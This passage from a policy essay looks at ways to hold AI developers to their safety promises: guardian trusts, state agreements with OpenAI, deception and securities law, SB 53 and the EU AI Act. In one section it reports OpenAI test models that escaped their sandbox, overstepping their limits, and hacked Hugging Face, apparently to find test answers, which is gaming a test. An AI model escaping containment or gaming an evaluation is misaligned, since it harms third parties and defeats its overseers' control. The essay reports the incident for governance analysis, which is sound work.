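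People who lose confidence in the Foundation can also withdraw their support. Richard Stallman resigned from its board in 2019 after public criticism of remarks he had made, and returned in March 2021. Thousands of programmers signed a letter calling for the whole board to resign, and Red Hat stopped funding the Foundation, but the board kept him. That June the developers of GCC, the GNU Project's main compiler, stopped requiring contributors to transfer their copyright to the Foundation, so it would own a smaller share of the program over time. The Foundation kept the copyrights it already held, and no program's licence changed.

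Programmers can limit a bad steward in this way because they own what the steward needs. Investors can do something similar by selling their shares. If Anthropic's trustees neglect safety, the public has nothing to withdraw, because it never gave them anything.

Another copyleft guardian, the KDE Free Qt Foundation, has even less power but has bound several successive owners of Qt, a set of tools for building graphical programs. Volunteers had used Qt to create KDE, a free desktop for Linux, and worried that Qt's owner, the Norwegian company Trolltech, might stop offering a free version. The two sides created the foundation in 1998. If Qt's owner goes twelve months without releasing a free edition, the foundation may publish Qt under a very permissive licence that lets anyone, including competitors, use it in closed products. KDE and Qt's owner each appoint two board members, and KDE's side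 prevails in a tie.

Nokia bought Trolltech in 2008 and later sold Qt to the Finnish company Digia, which spun it off as a separate business. The agreement applied throughout, and the foundation has never had to publish Qt itself. The foundation only has to notice that twelve months have passed without a free release of Qt. It doesn't need to understand the company's strategy or find a new chief executive. The company knows that it would lose much of its licence income if it missed that deadline.

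A safety guardian could hold a similar right that takes effect only after a stated event. For example, if the developer released a model without an outside test, the guardian could gain the right to publish the developer's internal test reports or to appoint an additional director. The guardian should not gain a right to publish the model's weights, since that could make an unsafe model more dangerous. This arrangement would work best alongside general oversight, because someone needs to use judgement when a test is out of date or a danger appears that nobody listed. The KDE foundation has no equivalent responsibility.

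### Writing a guardian's powers

A founder who wanted a guardian to have something between advice and dismissal could put the following terms in both the trust agreement and the charter, with illustrative numbers:

> (a) The Trustees may postpone the release of a model once, for up to 60 days, and will publish their reasons. (b) If the seat of a Trustee, or of a director whom the Trustees elect, is vacant for 60 days, the next eligible person on the Reserve List fills it until the Trustees choose someone else. (c) At least two Trustees must have worked for five years on AI safety or testing. (d) The Company will pay the Trust $20 million a year, three years in advance, for the Trust's own staff and advisers. (e) Stockholders may change or end the Trust without the Trustees' consent only if 85% of all votes support the proposal, including two-thirds of the shares that no founder, officer or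 director controls. The change takes effect 180 days after the Company publishes the proposal.

Under paragraph (b), a reserve director would have taken Kreps's seat on 21 July 2026, and the chief executive would have lost his deciding vote. The reserve list would need regular checks for conflicts of interest, since someone suitable in January might have joined a competitor by June.

Suppose the trustees postpone a release on 1 March under paragraph (a). The model can't go out before 30 April without their agreement. If stockholders publish a proposal on 2 March to abolish the trust, it can't take effect until 29 August, too late to end that delay. Stockholders can still use this override against trustees who obstruct every model without good reason, which was Fried's concern. The two-thirds requirement in paragraph (e) stops the founders from removing their supervisors with only their own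 votes and those of a few friendly stockholders.

Investors would object that 60 days is a long time when rivals release new models every few months. They might also fear that the trustees would routinely postpone every model. Requiring the trustees to publish their reasons would discourage that, and the founder could offer a shorter period if the Verifier has already given the model a favourable report. The trustees would object to paragraph (d) if the company could stop paying after three years, so the founder should make the payments a debt the company owes the trust rather than an item in its annual budget.

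## Using public authorities to enforce private promises

If a company does not pay a debt it owes to its trust, someone has to sue, and a small trust or charity may not have the money or the nerve. State attorneys general have salaried lawyers, can demand documents before they sue, and do not earn more when a model is released early. They and other officials can now enforce several kinds of promises that developers made voluntarily.

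### What OpenAI agreed with Delaware and California

OpenAI was a Delaware charity with headquarters and assets in California, so either state's attorney general could have asked a court to block its 2025 restructuring. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review in October 2024, when OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A year later she issued a Statement of No Objection in return for a list of commitments. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, put very similar terms into a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

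| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | What the term leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns | The directors judge what the mission requires |
| Safety and Security Committee | It stays with the Foundation, approves the company's safety decisions and can halt releases | A document that OpenAI had not published defines some of its powers |
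| Committee chair | The chair stays off the company's board but attends its meetings and receives its papers | The other members may sit on both boards |
| Teenagers and others at risk | OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks | Any particular measure |
| 2018 Charter | The company will publish it as the principles it follows | The company's certificate of incorporation does not include it |
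| Reporting | The company reports publicly each year on its mission, and its senior staff meet California's officials quarterly | What the report must disclose about safety |

The rule on safety decisions is much stronger than a public benefit corporation's ordinary balancing duty. It is in the company's certificate of incorporation and excludes profit from what directors weigh, so a stockholder could hardly sue them for delaying a model for safety reasons.

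The states can enforce these terms partly through their power over charities. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several advocates, argues that the attorneys general could step in if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if the committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. The advocates considered the result much better than OpenAI's first plan. They also noted that stockholders with two-thirds of the votes can remove up to a third of the company's board in any twelve months.

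The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a loss of its own right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. If the notice leaves out a material fact, the 21 days do not start. California can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. But the notice does not give the state a veto, so an attorney general who objects has to persuade a judge and has about three weeks to prepare.

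### How long the agreement lasts

The California agreement has no end date and can end only if both sides consent in writing. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement does not list penalties, so Bonta would have to ask the judge to order OpenAI to comply. His decision not to object was also conditional on OpenAI's information being accurate, so he might be able to challenge the restructuring itself if it was not. But a judge would be reluctant to unwind the restructuring now that investors have put in money based on it.

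Some of the most important terms can lapse sooner. The Foundation keeps its control, and its right to approve changes to the company's mission, only while it holds a special class of shares called Class N. The agreement lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up those shares. Giving them up would probably count as a change of control and require notice. California would then have to argue that the Foundation's directors, most of whom also sit on the company's board, had breached their duty to the charity.

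OpenAI and the attorneys general can also renegotiate the agreement, which gives the public no say in amendments. Both states elect their attorneys general, so a successor could release OpenAI from a term that Bonta or Jennings thought essential. California also has an economic interest in keeping OpenAI. The first numbered term keeps the company's headquarters in the state, and the introduction mentions thousands of jobs, so OpenAI could gain bargaining power by threatening to leave.

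Some critics thought the terms were weak from the start. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 counts against his claim, though that board lasted less than a week afterward.

### The first year

OpenAI has kept at least one of the easily checked promises. The California agreement required that, within a year, a second director besides the committee's chair serve only on the Foundation's board. *OpenAI Report Card* records that the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The California text calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", which could mean someone already on the board in 2025. Delaware's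 version requires only two directors who are not on the company's board. Nobody seems to have objected to the appointment of a newcomer, and Christiano was better qualified to judge safety than most candidates.

The attack on Hugging Face was a harder test. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the only internal service that connected their test environment to the outside. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to OpenAI's test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible.

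*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. California went further and sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control while ignoring signs that they had escaped. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also says OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, even though the 2025 agreement promises California "timely information" about its operations.

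These are allegations, and OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but does not mention the 2025 agreement. Bonta may have thought it would be easier to prove that OpenAI's public statements were misleading than that it broke any of the agreement's loosely worded terms.

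### Broken promises as deception

Under deception law, a company's statement on its website can be grounds for a legal claim even if the company has no agreement with anyone. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The agency does not need to show that the company meant to mislead anyone.

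The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced companies' privacy promises. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises and accepted a 20-year order. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC also objected in 2004 when Gateway Learning loosened its privacy policy and applied the change to information it had already collected. A safety regulator could use the same reasoning against a developer that rewrote its testing rules for a model it had nearly finished.

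Safety promises fit this law less well. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with letters may not have chosen it because the developer tests it for biological weapons risks, so the FTC might struggle to show that the promise affected the purchase. The FTC also usually recovers little money in its first case against a company. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's main method of recovering consumers' losses in court, so an order about future conduct is the more reliable result.

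In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and change how it designs its models. The FTC has not announced charges against either company.

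The states have similar laws, often with penalties for a first violation. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, before the Hugging Face attack, and is seeking up to $10,000 for each violation of its deceptive practices law. In August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about the attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). A developer that wanted to avoid public enforcement would have to satisfy all of these offices, so befriending one would offer much less protection.

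### What a company tells its investors

Since its public offering, Anthropic has also been answerable for what it told investors. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a buyer of shares issued in an offering can sue the company if the registration statement contained a materially false statement or left out a required fact. The buyer does not need to prove that the company knew of the error or omission, or to own the $2 million of stock that a Delaware stockholder would need to enforce the balancing duty.

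Suppose the prospectus had falsely said that an outside laboratory tested every model, and investors later found out. If the share price then fell from the $83 offering price to $70, a buyer could claim up to $13 a share, less any part of the fall that the company could show had another cause. For later statements, such as a remark to analysts, investors generally have to prove that the company acted dishonestly or recklessly.

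American judges often dismiss general claims of good conduct as "puffery", meaning praise that no sensible investor relies on. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected a claim based on an insurer's statements about its commitment to integrity and compliance. A court would probably dismiss a claim based on a promise to develop AI responsibly for the same reason, but not one based on a false statement about how many directors the trust elects.

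A company can also protect itself by warning in its prospectus that it may revise its safety policy at any time, because investors then cannot easily claim that a revision surprised them. Investors who do win receive money for their losses, but this does not make the company's models safer. The threat of a claim still gives a company's lawyers a strong reason to check safety statements against the facts before the company publishes them.

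### Laws that require a developer to follow its own policy

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, closes one of the gaps in deception law by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The state therefore does not have to show that anyone relied on the promise. Developers must also explain a material change within 30 days of making it. According to Davis Polk, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will likewise require large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks.

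The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable models. Developers can show compliance by following the code of practice the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to write a framework, follow it, and give the Commission's AI Office access to it.

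| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
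| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and financial services regulator | European Commission |

The American penalties are small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York cut its maximum penalty from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and applied the law to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If a judge counted only one violation, a $1 million fine in California would be trivial beside the $450 million a developer might gain by skipping a 45-day test. In the EU, a company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million.

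Illinois has passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank usually wary of regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes so quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence, in which companies design their own safeguards and the state checks their claims. One of the paper's writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI, but the description matches the law.

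SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Developers had to tell the state about incidents that killed or injured someone or caused catastrophic harm, and KQED reports that the law excluded the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. State senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, called this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

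A complaint about OpenAI's Astra models shows more clearly how the law is supposed to work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in September that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Before 2026, breaking such a promise would only have embarrassed the company. Now it may be a violation, but the Midas Project cannot sue because only the attorney general can seek the penalty.

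### Why a vague promise becomes safer

These laws have the unfortunate side effect of discouraging specific promises. A developer that promises to test every model for 45 days and stops after 40 has broken the law, but if it had promised only "appropriate" testing, it almost certainly would not have. A careful lawyer would therefore advise every developer to promise less, and the advice would most affect the developers that had been promising the most. Deception and securities law encourage the same caution.

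Anthropic has already separated its legally required commitments from its voluntary ones. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53, and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. It may have done this only to keep the documents clear, since the voluntary policy covers matters that SB 53 does not address. SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk also covers the voluntary policy, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Still, Anthropic's more ambitious promises are now in the voluntary policy, which the state has less power to enforce.

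A statute can reduce the incentive to make vague promises by setting a minimum. SB 53 sets one for the subjects a framework must cover, which include how the developer decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what it will do about it, how it protects its weights, and how it uses outside assessors. A developer cannot skip a difficult subject, but it can choose a high threshold or a weak safeguard. The EU's code goes somewhat further, because a signatory has to define the levels of risk it considers acceptable and justify them to a regulator that can ask questions. A stricter law could fix the number of days or require a favourable report from an outside tester. That would remove the incentive to be vague, but the legislature would have to keep the test up to date, and would probably do so more slowly than an arbitrator.

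Developers that want to promise more than the minimum would still need some protection for honest mistakes. A legislature could give them a short period to correct a late report, similar to the one version 3 of the GPL allows for a first violation, and keep the full penalty for a release made without the test.

A developer can also use these laws to strengthen a private contract. If it included the rewritten testing promise in the framework it publishes under SB 53, releasing a model without the Verifier's favourable report would break both the contract and the statute. The organisations in Schedule B could ask a court for an immediate order, and the attorney general could seek a penalty even if those organisations had closed or lost interest. The developer could still amend the framework on its own, but the contract would bind it until the organisations agreed to a change.

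### When the government wants fewer limits

Public enforcement depends on officials who want the promise kept. A federal executive order told agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override one. In November 2026, a broad AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still pending in Congress. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be the obvious targets. The California agreement is probably safer, because it rests on the state's long-standing authority over charities and on OpenAI's consent.

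The federal government has also punished a developer for keeping a restriction. Anthropic had held a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put terms allowing "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

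On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers through which an enemy could spy on or sabotage military systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same day. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Later that month Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeal court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another statute, so Anthropic remained excluded from defence contracts, though other agencies could still buy from it. The court planned to hear arguments in May, and a later ruling or settlement may have changed this.

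The department had a serious argument that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool, and that commanders cannot depend on a company's permission in the middle of an operation. But it could have acted on that view by buying from another supplier. Treating the company as a security threat went much further, and other developers will have noticed the consequences of refusing.

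Anthropic's refusal is some of the best evidence that a developer's leaders can stick to a limit when doing so becomes expensive. But the limits were terms Anthropic had set for its customer, so if its executives had given in, nobody else could have held them to those limits.

A contract with an outside organisation would have let Anthropic reply that it had no power to agree. The department might have imposed its sanctions anyway, and a lawful government order usually excuses a company from a contract it can no longer perform. A safety contract could borrow the GPL's stricter rule, which stops distribution when obligations conflict. If a customer or an official demanded a model without its agreed safeguards, the developer would have to withhold the model from that customer unless the law compelled the developer to supply it. The developer would lose the sale, as Anthropic did, but could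 not give up the safeguard to win the customer back.
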